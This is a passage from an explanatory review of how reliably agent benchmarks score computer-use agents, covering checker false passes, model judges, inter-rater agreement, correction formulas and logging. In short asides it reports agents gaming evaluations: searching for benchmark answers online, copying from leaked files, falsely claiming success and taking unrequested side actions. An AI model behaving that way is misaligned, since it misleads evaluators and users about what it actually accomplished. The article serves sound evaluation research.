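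Earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite found that wrong patches could pass on about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a vetted version of SWE-bench. These errors raised agents' scores by only about 2 points, but they made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

The experiments are more informative than the point totals, because awarding the points involves a good deal of judgment. Zhu and colleagues fault WebArena in their main text for not testing its model judge, but they give it the point for this in their item-by-item assessment because its developers had measured the judge's accuracy. τ-bench gets a point for having no vulnerabilities in its implementation, even though an agent that does nothing scores 38%.

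The researchers also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. The repairs cut the benchmark's overestimate of agents' performance by 33 points. One of its checks had looked for a command in a database log without confirming that the command ever ran.

### Testing checkers with wrong answers

The most direct way to measure false passes is to give a checker wrong answers and count how many it accepts. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) did this on several benchmarks. The team, mostly from ByteDance, was building a program that writes checkers automatically and needed trustworthy official verdicts for comparison.

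When a benchmark supplied a reference solution as a list of actions, the team used it to make four kinds of test answer. The checker should pass the reference itself and a harmless variation of it, and fail both an answer that does nothing and a near-miss that leaves out one step or slightly changes one value. For other benchmarks, the team cut the reference solution short or damaged its output. When the checker's verdict differed from the expected one, a person decided whether the checker or the test answer was wrong.

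| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Tasks with a confirmed defect |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (professional work) | 82 | 27 accept a wrong result or reject a right one |
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 106 | 36 give full marks to an incomplete fix |
| τ²-bench (successor to τ-bench) | 146 | 33 accept a near-miss, and 23 others give full marks for doing nothing |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 accept a damaged result |
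| Terminal-Bench-Science | 39 | 3 accept a damaged result |

Agents' Last Exam is the closest of these to computer use, but the audit covered only tasks that can run without a display. The other benchmarks involve programming, command lines or customer service.

For Agents' Last Exam, one model read about 43,000 lines of checker code and reported 723 suspected defects. A second model tried to refute them, and 158 remained. The team could build and run counterexamples for 70 and confirmed 36, spread over 27 tasks. Another 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks on the team's machines. If we include the untested suspicions, 62 of the 82 tasks have a confirmed or suspected defect.

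Checkers for the 27 tasks erred in both directions, but they were more often too lenient. Of the 158 suspected defects, 91 made the checker too lenient and 29 made it too strict. One checker for a data-processing task compared five totals but did not check which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to a result that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Another passed a medical-style survival analysis in which random numbers had replaced the survival times.

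Zhang and colleagues consider DeepSWE's hand-written checkers the strongest they examined. They removed one block of changes at a time from the reference fix, and on 36 of the 106 tasks the checkers gave full marks to at least one of these incomplete fixes. Removing some of those blocks may have been harmless. When they removed single lines instead, the checkers gave full marks on 50 tasks, but in at least 18 of them the missing line was only a comment or documentation.

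All these figures give the share of tasks with a gap in the checker, not the share of wrong runs that pass. A task counts even if the checker passes only one wrong answer, and real agents may never produce that answer. That share also depends on how hard someone searches for gaps. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on checker errors, reports that an automated search found a passing wrong patch for 18.4% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt, and for 28.5% with repeated attempts.

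The Terminal-Bench results give a rough estimate of how often tests pass wrong answers. The team made 133 altered versions of correct solutions, and the official tests accepted 44. Review found that 34 of those 44 still met every requirement, so 10 were false passes. If all 89 rejected versions were wrong, the tests passed 10 of 99 wrong answers, or about 10%. The same calculation gives 5 of 105, or about 5%, for Terminal-Bench-Science. Mistakes that agents make themselves could be easier or harder to catch.

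### One wrong number in 38 documents

In September 2026, Shi and colleagues reported a test on office work in fields such as finance, law and engineering. For each of 38 tasks, they took a finished document and falsified its most important number. None of the 38 checkers failed the altered documents. Twenty-five gave full marks. The other 13 detected the wrong number but lowered the score by only 0.4% to 10.7%, because that number was one item in a weighted average.

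The false-pass rate here depends on what counts as a pass. Of the 38 wrong documents, 25 (66%) passed if a pass requires a perfect score, and all 38 passed if it requires only 85%. A threshold below 100% is especially likely to pass wrong work on long tasks with many checkpoints. With 27 equally weighted checkpoints, about the average in OSWorld 2.0, one wrong number would lower a partial score by 3.7 percentage points.

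Scale AI has a commercial interest in this result, since the article promotes the company's method of building checkers and the tasks come from the company's training data. Coding models wrote the checkers, so the test doesn't show how well a public benchmark's hand-written checkers would do. All 603 checkers that Scale generated this way had given their reference answers full marks, so the result also suggests that passing a reference test proves little about a checker.

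### How developers can catch false passes

The easiest safeguard is to run an agent that does nothing, which requires no model and shows how many tasks an agent can pass without acting. But of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, included results for a trivial agent. Developers should also test other trivial strategies, such as answering FAIL to every OSWorld task.

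Testing a checker with an agent that does nothing won't reveal its subtler gaps. The 33 τ²-bench tasks in the table correctly reject such an agent, but on average they catch only 53% of near-misses. Finding those gaps requires testing the checker with deliberately corrupted answers, which programmers call mutation testing. Someone has to review the corrupted answers that pass, because most of those on Terminal-Bench turned out to be acceptable.

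Shi and colleagues recommend running such a test before using a checker. They also recommend making essential facts a hard requirement, so that a document with the wrong headline number fails however good the rest is.

But stricter checks can cause false fails. *Checking the Checkers* cites a case where models wrote extra tests to close gaps in coding benchmarks, and 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Using a model judge instead can let wrong work pass. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared the judges of several web benchmarks with its own and found that the benchmarks' judges had false-pass rates above 20%.

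*OSWORLD 2.0* therefore audited its checkers both for passing wrong work and for failing correct work. A coding agent first wrote tests of the scoring rules. Two people then independently completed each task and checked that the scoring covered the main work. Finally, several leading agents attempted the task, which revealed solutions that its author hadn't expected.

To find false passes, the developers looked for ways to earn credit without doing what the user asked. They reviewed the checkers by hand, read the agents' trajectories and had coding agents write adversarial tests. For example, a checker for the shortest walking route would also accept a driving route if it looked only at the places along the way. To find false fails, they looked for acceptable answers that lost points for harmless differences in format. If they could define the range of valid answers, they loosened the checker.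 Otherwise, they tightened the instruction or removed the task.

The audits probably didn't catch everything. Shi and colleagues criticize an OSWorld 2.0 task in which an agent that schedules a meeting at a slightly wrong time scores zero, the same as an agent that never tried. When XLANG Lab corrects such a task, it publishes a new numbered release and leaves the old one unchanged, so scores from the same release stay comparable.

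### How the two errors combine

Let p be the share of tasks that an agent really completes, a the share of completed tasks that the checker rejects, and b the share of uncompleted tasks that it accepts. Completed tasks then add p(1 − a) to the reported success rate and uncompleted tasks add (1 − p)b, so

reported rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

The effect depends on how good the agent is. If a and b are both 5%, the formula gives:

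| True success rate | Reported success rate | False passes as a share of recorded passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.0% | 32% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 5% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 0.6% |

False passes therefore matter most for weak agents and hard benchmarks, while false fails matter most for strong agents. False passes are a bigger concern on OSWorld 2.0 than on the original OSWorld, where the best agents now fail few tasks.

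If a and b are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1, checker errors shrink the gaps between agents' scores but don't change their ranking. The formula can be rewritten as b + (1 − a − b)p, so the measured gap between two agents is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b. In the table, a true gap of 80 points becomes 72.

The ranking can change when the checker treats agents differently. Suppose the stronger of two agents often uses unusual methods that the checker doesn't recognize:

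| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (p) | 60% | 55% |
| False-fail rate (a) | 15% | 5% |
| False-pass rate (b) | 5% | 5% |
| Completed tasks that pass, as a share of all tasks | 51.0% | 52.25% |
| Uncompleted tasks that pass, as a share of all tasks | 2.0% | 2.25% |
| Reported success rate | 53.0% | 54.5% |

The weaker agent ranks first by 1.5 points, although it completes 5 percentage points fewer tasks. The false-pass rate can also differ between agents, for example if one tends to stop early with a result that looks finished.

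An evaluator who knows a and b can recover the true rate:

p = (reported rate − b) / (1 − a − b).

For the stronger agent, this gives (0.53 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 0.60.

Such a correction is easy to apply in the wrong direction. Zhu and colleagues assume that both error rates equal e, so a true success rate of p is reported as e + (1 − 2e)p. They apply this formula to BIRD, a benchmark of database queries in which a review of 500 tasks found 11.65% of the reference queries wrong. They substitute the reported rate for p, which lowers the top entry's score from 74.9% to about 69.1%. That is correct if 11.65% of the recorded passes and 11.65% of the recorded failures are wrong. But if the checker has an 11.65% chance of misjudging any given answer, the evaluator has to solve for p, which raises the score to 82.5%. An increase is more plausible, because a wrong reference query will mostly reject right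 answers.

a and b are hard to measure because nobody knows in advance which tasks an agent completed. It's easier to start from the recorded verdicts and review a sample of both passes and failures. For the stronger agent, reviewers would find that about 4% of the passes and 19% of the failures were wrong. The correction from the previous section then gives a success rate of 0.53 × 0.96 + 0.19 × 0.47, or about 60%.

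## How reliable are human and model judges?

Reviewing verdicts makes a score more accurate only if the reviewers are right. Some benchmarks have no scripted checker, so their scores depend entirely on human or model judges.

Tests on live websites need judges because stored answers go out of date. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that 47% of the 650 tasks it examined from Mind2Web, an older set of web tasks, were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. A stored answer is useless for a task such as finding the cheapest flight next Friday. The paper therefore introduced Online-Mind2Web, which relies on judges. Open-ended work also needs judges, because a script can't list every acceptable version of a financial memo.

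A judge usually receives the instruction, the agent's actions and some screenshots. The WebVoyager benchmark's model judge also receives the agent's final answer, and Xue and colleagues found that it often accepted false claims in that answer. A judge that sees only the last screenshot avoids this problem but can miss earlier steps, such as setting a price filter.

### Precision, recall and kappa

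Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with labels they trust. The table covers 300 runs by Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on Online-Mind2Web. Both people and WebJudge, a model judge that Xue and colleagues developed, labeled each run. The counts are calculated from the percentages Xue and colleagues published.

| | People: completed | People: not completed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
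| WebJudge: pass | 129 | 13 | 142 |
| WebJudge: fail | 40 | 118 | 158 |
| Total | 169 | 131 | 300 |

Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are right, here 129 of 142, or 91%. Recall is the share of completed runs that the judge passes, here 129 of 169, or 76%. The judge wrongly failed the other 24% and passed 13 of the 131 uncompleted runs, or 10%.

WebJudge and the people agreed on 247 of the 300 runs, or 82%. Raw agreement like this can be misleading, though. If an agent completes 20% of its tasks, a judge that fails every run without looking agrees with people 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that chance would produce:

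kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if the two raters kept their overall pass rates but gave unrelated verdicts. Human raters passed 56.3% of the runs and WebJudge passed 47.3%, so p_e = 0.563 × 0.473 + 0.437 × 0.527 = 0.497. Kappa is then (0.823 − 0.497) / (1 − 0.497), or about 0.65. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and a judge that marks every run as failed gets 0.

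A judge's precision also depends on the agent, because false passes make up a larger share of a weak agent's passes. With the same error rates, WebJudge's precision would fall to about 46% on an agent that completes 10% of its tasks.

### How often do people agree?

Researchers test model judges against human verdicts, so the quality of those verdicts limits what they can learn about a model judge. For *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts on web agents labeled 1,302 runs from five benchmarks. They read the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and could open the website if those weren't enough. A second expert labeled the WebArena runs of one GPT-4o-based agent and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them. The team did not measure agreement on the other agents or benchmarks.

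Two later studies found less agreement. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, two contract annotators agreed on 79.6% of 103 web runs, with a kappa of 0.57. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, two groups of people agreed on 85.6% of 104 runs, with a kappa of 0.59. Those 104 runs included every run on which two models had disagreed, so agreement on ordinary runs would probably be higher.

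People also differ in how readily they overrule a checker. One group thought the checker was wrong on 20.2% of the 104 failures it recorded, and the other group thought so for 13.5%. GPT-5.5 also rejected 13.5%, and Claude Sonnet rejected 7.7%. An audit of the same runs could therefore report 21 checker errors or 14, depending only on which group reviewed them.

Expert labels can also be wrong in ways that agreement doesn't reveal. A reviewer for *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* reread 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench experts had labeled successful and judged 8 of them unsuccessful. In one, the user wanted an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose one with a phone screenshot. Only one reviewer checked the runs, using the team's own guidelines, so some of the 8 disagreements may reflect a stricter standard rather than mistakes by the experts.

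### The model judges of 2025

Lù and colleagues tested 12 model judges against expert labels, and none reached 70% precision. The best was GPT-4o when given the agent's actions and reasoning and a text listing of the final page. It had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall, so about 30% of the runs it marked as successful were ones the experts had labeled failures. Scripted checkers had higher precision but missed far more successes.

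The precision looks low partly because the agents were weak. Experts labeled only about 27% of runs successful. At that success rate, a judge with these figures passes about 14% of the failed runs.

Errors of this size can still change a ranking. On WebArena, the experts gave the GPT-4o agent a success rate of 42.3% and an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. According to figures that Xue and colleagues reproduce, the GPT-4o judge gave them 50.0% and 52.6%, which reversed their order.

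These judges seem to have relied heavily on the agent's own account. GPT-4o mini had 64.5% precision when it saw the final screenshot and 60.7% when it saw neither the screenshot nor the page's text.

WebJudge tries to give the model better evidence without overwhelming it. It works in three steps:

1. A model lists the task's key points, such as the location and minimum rating in a restaurant search.
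2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps the most relevant ones.
3. It decides from the key points, the chosen screenshots and the agent's actions, ignoring the agent's final answer.

Using OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with human judges on 85.7% of runs, averaged over six agents with 300 tasks each. WebVoyager's judge, also using o4-mini, agreed with them on 78.7%. The agents' success rates according to WebJudge differed from those according to human judges by only 3.8 percentage points on average, because its false passes offset some of its false fails.

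WebJudge's error varies widely between agents. Human judges put the success rate at 61.3% for OpenAI's Operator and 56.3% for Claude Computer Use 3.7, a gap of 5 points. WebJudge put the rates at 58.3% and 47.3%, a gap of 11 points. Even a judge with a small average error can more than double the measured difference between two leading agents.

WebJudge later reached 82.0% precision on AgentRewardBench, well above the earlier judges, partly because it was strict. On WorkArena++, a harder version of WorkArena, it gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet a success rate of 3.5%, compared with 18.4% from the experts.

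### The Universal Verifier

In April 2026, Microsoft researchers published a more elaborate judge, the Universal Verifier. Its main steps are:

1. A model writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points, from the instruction alone. When one model call both wrote and scored the rubric, it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. The model must also avoid inventing requirements. An earlier version demanded ticket details and web links for a task that only asked for a concert and some songs by the performers.
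2. A model rates every screenshot against every criterion and keeps the most relevant few for each. A criterion that the agent met early in a long run therefore keeps its evidence.
3. The verifier scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's actions alone and then with the screenshots. Differences between the two can expose false claims. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, but the page on its screen gave 2.8%.
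4. The verifier looks for side effects. One user asked for a comparison of delivery times for a car part, and the agent also put the part in the shopping cart.
5. It gives separate scores for process and outcome. The process score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the agent worked under the circumstances. The outcome is a pass or a fail, depending on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that reports a CAPTCHA it couldn't get past can earn full marks for process but still fails on outcome.

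All this takes many model calls, 65 for a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria.

The researchers tested the verifier on 140 runs labeled by their own experts and 106 Online-Mind2Web runs labeled by the contract annotators. The table gives the outcome results, averaged over three repeats for the Universal Verifier and for the rival judges on their original models. "False passes" is the share of failed runs that the judge passed, and "false fails" is the share of completed runs that it failed.

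| Judge and model | In-house: false passes | In-house: false fails | In-house: kappa | Online-Mind2Web: false passes | Online-Mind2Web: false fails | Online-Mind2Web: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
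| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The paper's abstract contrasts the Universal Verifier's near-zero false-pass rate with rates of at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge and 22% for WebJudge, but those two figures come from older models. With GPT-5.2 in all three judges, the in-house false-pass rates are 10% for WebVoyager's judge, 7% for WebJudge and 1% for the Universal Verifier, so the newer model accounts for most of the difference. However, the newer model also made the other two judges fail much more correct work, and the Universal Verifier's kappa was still clearly higher.

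The researchers also used the in-house set to develop the verifier. Over 32 experiments, they revised the verifier and measured kappa on those 140 runs until kappa reached about 0.7, so the set can't show how well the verifier works on new runs. The set contains only about 59 failed runs, too few to establish a false-pass rate near 1%. Even if the verifier passed none of them, the true rate could be as high as 6%. All 246 runs in the two sets came from one small agent, Fara-7B.

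The Online-Mind2Web labels have a different problem, because the annotators could change them after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning. They first judged each run on their own, then changed 34 outcome verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure in agreement with the verifier. The table uses the final labels. Against the original labels, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, and it marked 62% of the completed runs as failures.

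Before the annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, their kappa with each other was 0.57, well above the verifier's 0.39. This undermines the claim that the verifier agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other.

The Universal Verifier was probably right about many of the changed verdicts. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the filters correctly, but the results showed a cheaper car than the one it chose. The annotator had trusted the careful-looking process and missed the cheaper car. Still, annotators did not read similar arguments from the other two judges, which gives the Universal Verifier an advantage in the comparison. A fairer test would show annotators the reasoning of all three judges without naming the judges.

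A low false-pass rate is useful when choosing training examples, because a failed run marked as a success can reinforce bad behavior. But for measuring a success rate, false passes and false fails need to balance. In another test on the in-house runs, human labels gave a success rate of about 58%. With GPT-5.2 scoring the rubrics, the verifier had no false passes but 28% false fails, which implies a reported rate of 42%. With GPT-5.1, it had 12% false passes and 14% false fails, which implies a rate of 55%, much closer to the human figure.

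The verifier's strictness also matters when researchers use it to check other judges. On Online-Mind2Web, it gave an agent based on GPT-5 a success rate of 48.6%, while the benchmark's own judge gave 62.0%. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* treats the verifier's verdicts as correct, so it counts many of the benchmark's passes as false. But if the verifier made the same errors on GPT-5 as on Fara-7B, with 8% false passes and 31% false fails, the correction formula from the previous section would give a true rate of (0.486 − 0.08) / 0.61, or about 67%, higher than either judge's figure. Without human labels for the GPT-5 runs, we can't tell which judge was closer.

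### Inspecting the machine

A judge that reads only the record of a run can miss some failures, such as a document that looks finished on the screen but was never saved. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge from Google and the University of Hong Kong that can inspect the machine after the run.

VeriCUA first looks at the available applications, folders and databases, then turns the instruction into a list of requirements. For each one, it chooses a check, such as reading a file, querying a database or taking a new screenshot. It can't change anything on the machine. It may use the agent's statement that it finished to decide where to look, but doesn't count it as evidence. VeriCUA confirms a requirement only with evidence stored on the machine, such as a file, and rejects one only if two separate checks contradict it. If the evidence is insufficient, it abstains.

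In one phone task, the user asked for a single video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. Two other automated judges passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media storage.

Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a simple judge that was given only the instruction and the final screenshot, and with a checker that a model wrote for each task. All three used Gemini 3 Flash. The reference verdicts came from the benchmarks' own checkers. ScienceBoard tests the use of scientific software.

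| | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passes, simple judge | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| False passes, model-written checker | 16.9% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| False passes, VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| False fails, VeriCUA | 12.1% | 28.7% | 40.0% |
| Runs on which VeriCUA abstained | 18% | 22% | 30% |

The table counts abstentions as fails, which lowers VeriCUA's false passes but raises its false fails. Both figures also depend on the official checkers, which make mistakes too. Sun and colleagues estimate that in about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false passes on OSWorld, the agent had completed the task and the official checker was wrong. If so, VeriCUA's false-pass rate there was about 5% rather than 13.9%.

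On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA reached a decision on 45% of the runs and recognized 57.6% of the successes when it could check only the screen. With access to files and databases, those figures rose to 82% and 87.9%, and the number of false passes stayed the same.

VeriCUA's advantage is smaller when it has only a recording. On OSReward, a set of 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, it agreed with people 87.2% of the time, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same Gemini model and 89.7% for a single call to Claude Opus 4.8. On the 284 hardest runs, VeriCUA scored 70.4%, the single Gemini call 57.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 69.7%. Current models therefore judge typical runs well, but even the best of the three misjudged about 30% of the hard ones. VeriCUA also uses at least 345,000 tokens per OSReward run, about ten times as many as three simpler judges together.

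### Does voting make judges more reliable?

A model judge, unlike a scripted checker, may give identical files different scores. Shi and colleagues gave their production judge three identical copies of one output, and it scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. Andreux and colleagues found that verdicts varied even at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model's replies most repeatable. The Universal Verifier's in-house kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 across repeats of the same test.

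Averaging over many tasks hides much of the instability in a model judge's verdicts. When Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge with GPT-4o three times on the same recorded runs, the six agents' success rates had an average standard deviation of 1.1 points. Individual verdicts can change more often than that figure suggests, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the success rate.

A common remedy is to ask the judge several times and take the majority verdict. Andreux and colleagues used three GPT-4o calls per run on WebVoyager and five GPT-4.1 calls for the WebArena tasks that needed a model judge. If a judge has a probability q of being wrong about a particular run, and its errors on separate calls are independent, the probability that a majority of three is wrong is

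3q² − 2q³.

If a judge is wrong about a task with probability q, and its errors are independent across runs, the majority vote of three runs is wrong with probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³. Voting therefore reduces the chance of a wrong verdict from 0.3 to 0.216 when q = 0.3, but increases it from 0.6 to 0.648 when q = 0.6. If the judge is wrong every time, voting changes nothing.

Suppose a judge always misjudges 12 runs out of 100, is wrong 30% of the time on 10 others, and is always right on the rest. Judging each run once produces 15 errors on average. Taking the majority of three judgments per run reduces that to about 14, and no number of votes can bring it below 12.

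When Sun and colleagues called a simple judge ten times per run on OSReward, its accuracy rose only from 82.2% to 83.5% overall, and from 57.4% to 58.5% on the hard runs. Most of the judge's errors were therefore consistent across calls, so repetition couldn't remove them.

Missing evidence is one cause of consistent errors. A judge at Scale AI received the text and tables of a financial memo, but not its charts. The memo was the reference answer, yet the judge scored it only 0.5. It gave credit for the charts even though it noted that it couldn't verify them. When Shi and colleagues added a model that could read the charts, the score rose to 0.98. Collecting more votes from the original judge would not have fixed the error, because the judge still wouldn't have had the charts.

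Using different models as judges removes errors that only one of them makes, but models can also share mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet agreed on 93 (about 89%) of the 104 runs that people reviewed for Dong and colleagues, but each model agreed with each group of people only 76% to 82% of the time. If the people were right in most of the cases where they and the models disagreed, a vote between the two models would often have confirmed a shared error.

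Extra judge passes are more useful when they bring in new evidence. On a set of difficult phone runs, three combined VeriCUA passes agreed with the official checkers 80.9% of the time, and adding a fourth pass that could also examine images raised agreement to 87.0%. Part of that gain came from having an extra pass, but the image check also helped when the number of passes stayed the same.

Evaluators can still use split votes to choose which runs a person should read first. People should also read a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, because a judge that makes the same mistake every time never produces a split vote.

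## What must be logged for a verdict to be checked?

A person or a model can correct a verdict only if the record of the run contains the evidence. Many benchmarks publish only a pass or a fail for each task, so their verdicts can't be checked. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should also keep the agent's inputs, steps and final output, along with what the checker or judge received and decided.

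### What each part of a record exposes

| Part of the record | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|
| Instruction, prompts and settings, as sent to the model | Conflicting instructions, missing tools, the wrong model version |
| Screenshots before and after each action | Missed clicks, frozen applications, correct work that the checker rejected |
| Actions and tool responses | Shortcuts, invalid commands, answers copied from a leaked file |
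| Network traffic | Blocked pages, server errors, forms that the agent never submitted |
| Timestamps | Slow loading, delays in the service that runs the model |
| Final files and application state | Unsaved work, false passes, unwanted changes |
| Reason for stopping and usage counts | Crashes, exhausted credit, step limits |
| Checker's version, input and verdict | Faulty comparisons, outdated reference answers |

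Evaluators should store each page as the model received it, because the scaffold may have shortened it. *Environment Maps* (Feng, Sharma and Maamari, 2026) tested a web agent that received at most 20,000 characters of text per page. Of 122,523 page views, 8.0% reached that limit, and on the shop-administration site 24.1% did. A reviewer who sees only the full page might blame the agent for missing a table row that the scaffold had cut.

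The model's name isn't enough to identify it either. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) found that some providers replace a model without changing its name, and that a reseller could serve differently compressed versions under one name. Even the audit by Dong and colleagues omits the exact revision of Claude Sonnet that labeled its runs from its files, so nobody can repeat the labeling precisely.

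Action logs can also show that an agent passed by taking a shortcut. In their logs, Kapoor and colleagues found agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. They also found a data leak in one τ-bench scaffold and excluded that scaffold's results.

### What happens without screenshots?

Dong and colleagues measured how much their audit of 150 recorded failures depended on screenshots. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet labeled the runs with and without the screenshots, and could read the agent's reasoning and actions in both cases.

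| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed without screenshots | 12 of 150 | 13 of 150 |
| False fails found with screenshots | 14 | 10 |
| False fails found without screenshots | 8 | 6 |

An audit using GPT-5.5 alone would have classed 9.3% of recorded failures as false fails when it had screenshots and 5.3% when it did not. The two models also agreed less often without screenshots, and their kappa fell from 0.71 to 0.60.

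This is probably because a list of actions shows where the agent clicked but not what happened next. Some verdicts may have changed only because a model can label the same run differently on a second reading, but that wouldn't normally make both models find about 40% fewer false fails.

Even if every screenshot is kept, a judge doesn't have to look at all of them. The Universal Verifier, for example, selects the few most relevant to each criterion.

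### Scoring old runs again

If the record contains everything a checker needs, evaluators can fix the checker and run it on old results without running the agents again. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* explains how this works for web tasks. Each run produces two files, one with the agent's structured answer and one with the network traffic between the browser and the site. The traffic file uses HAR, a standard format that lists every request with its address, type and response.

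One task asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The checker compares the months and counts in the answer file with the reference. Another task asks the agent to open its to-do page on GitLab. For this task, the checker also searches the traffic file for a visit to the right address.

The result file includes the task's revision number and two checksums, which are codes that change whenever the checker's software or the task data changes. Readers can use them to confirm that two scores come from the same test. The file also shows the agent's answer before and after conversion to a standard form, so readers can see whether the conversion caused a mismatch. If the checker crashes, the software reports an error instead of a failed task.

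Feng and colleagues recorded the network traffic for all 812 WebArena tasks and scored it this way. In early tests, they also tried separate checkers for each task, as in the original WebArena. Those checkers passed some wrong work, including made-up answers, that a full inspection of the traffic caught.

An old run can be rescored only if its log contains what the new checker needs. A browser traffic file is little help with an agent such as Baya, which calls a website's API directly. Even a complete log of requests may not show what a site saved. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) notes that MedAgentBench, a benchmark of medical-record tasks, scores a change to a medical record from the agent's request, without checking the record afterwards. If the system accepted the request but stored the wrong value, the agent would still pass.

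Saved output files allow a similar check outside the browser. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, reran the checkers of Agents' Last Exam on the files that five agents had produced. They could not do this offline for 11 of the 108 tasks. On the other 97, between 2 and 9 recorded passes per agent became failures, and one or two recorded failures became passes. These disagreements show which runs to investigate, but the second verdict may be wrong, because the offline setup could differ from the original.

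The stored evidence must also belong to the right run and the right version of the test. In *AgentEval*, Gao (2026) introduced faults, such as a mismatched task specification or run identity, into 48 copies of stored evidence. A check that only confirmed the files were intact missed 36 faults that Gao's system caught by also comparing these identities.

### Did the agent fail, or the machine?

Sediqin and colleagues separate infrastructure failures from the agent's own failures before they measure how much an agent's results vary. They check how the run ended, the text of the trajectory, and usage counts such as the number of tool calls. They treat exhausted credit, a dead virtual machine or a run without any tool calls as signs of an infrastructure failure, and exclude runs they classify this way.

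These signs can mislead an evaluator who uses them one at a time. A run may have no tool calls because the machine never started or because the model refused the task. Kirgis and colleagues point out that benchmarks score refusals as failures, so evaluators need the model's reply to tell the difference. Credit can run out because the evaluator's balance was low or because the agent wasted it.

In Gao's experiment, 2 of 32 runs stopped with a system error that the agent triggered by reusing an identifier with different request settings. Gao counted both runs separately, as interrupted, and did not replace them.

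*Coati* (2026), a study of phone agents, avoids most of this ambiguity by excluding and rerunning a test only if the environment failed before the agent's first action, since the agent can't have caused such a failure. It applies this rule to every agent. The rule doesn't cover later failures, such as a website going down halfway through a task, so evaluators still have to investigate those.

Excluding runs can change the score considerably. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and passes 60, while another 10 runs crash. Its success rate is 60% if the crashes count as failures and 66.7% if they are excluded. The higher figure is fairer if the crashes were random, but too high if they happened mostly on long, difficult tasks. Evaluators should therefore report the number of excluded runs and both success rates.

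### Why did the agent fail?

After setting aside false fails, broken tasks and unclear cases, Dong and colleagues were left with 122 genuine failures. They attributed each one to the earliest mistake that made the run fail.

| Cause | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Planning** | **43** | **35.2%** |
| Kept replanning without finding a workable alternative | 20 | 16.4% |
| Violated the instruction | 18 | 14.8% |
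| Relied on a feature that doesn't exist | 5 | 4.1% |
| **Execution** | **17** | **13.9%** |
| Chose the wrong place or control on the screen | 9 | 7.4% |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 6 | 4.9% |
| Lost information from an earlier step | 2 | 1.6% |
| **Verification and feedback** | **48** | **39.3%** |
| Repeated an action that had no effect | 36 | 29.5% |
| Stopped too early | 8 | 6.6% |
| Failed to check the result properly | 4 | 3.3% |
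| **Other** | **6** | **4.9%** |
| **Ambiguous** | **8** | **6.6%** |

In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results", so more accurate clicks wouldn't have helped.

The two models agreed less on why a run failed (kappa 0.41) than on whether it was a genuine failure (kappa 0.71), so the causes are less certain than the verdicts. One difficulty is that different failures can look the same on the screen. An agent that repeats itself may have a planning failure, because it can't think of another approach, or a feedback failure, because it has a workable plan but doesn't notice that its action did nothing.

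This distinction determines which cause appears most common. If the 20 replanning failures counted as feedback failures, verification and feedback would account for 55.7% of failures and planning for 18.9%. If the 36 repeated actions counted as planning failures, planning would account for 64.8%. Execution stays at 13.9% either way. The finding that it was the smallest of the three groups is therefore more reliable than the order of the other two, unless the repeated actions move to planning.

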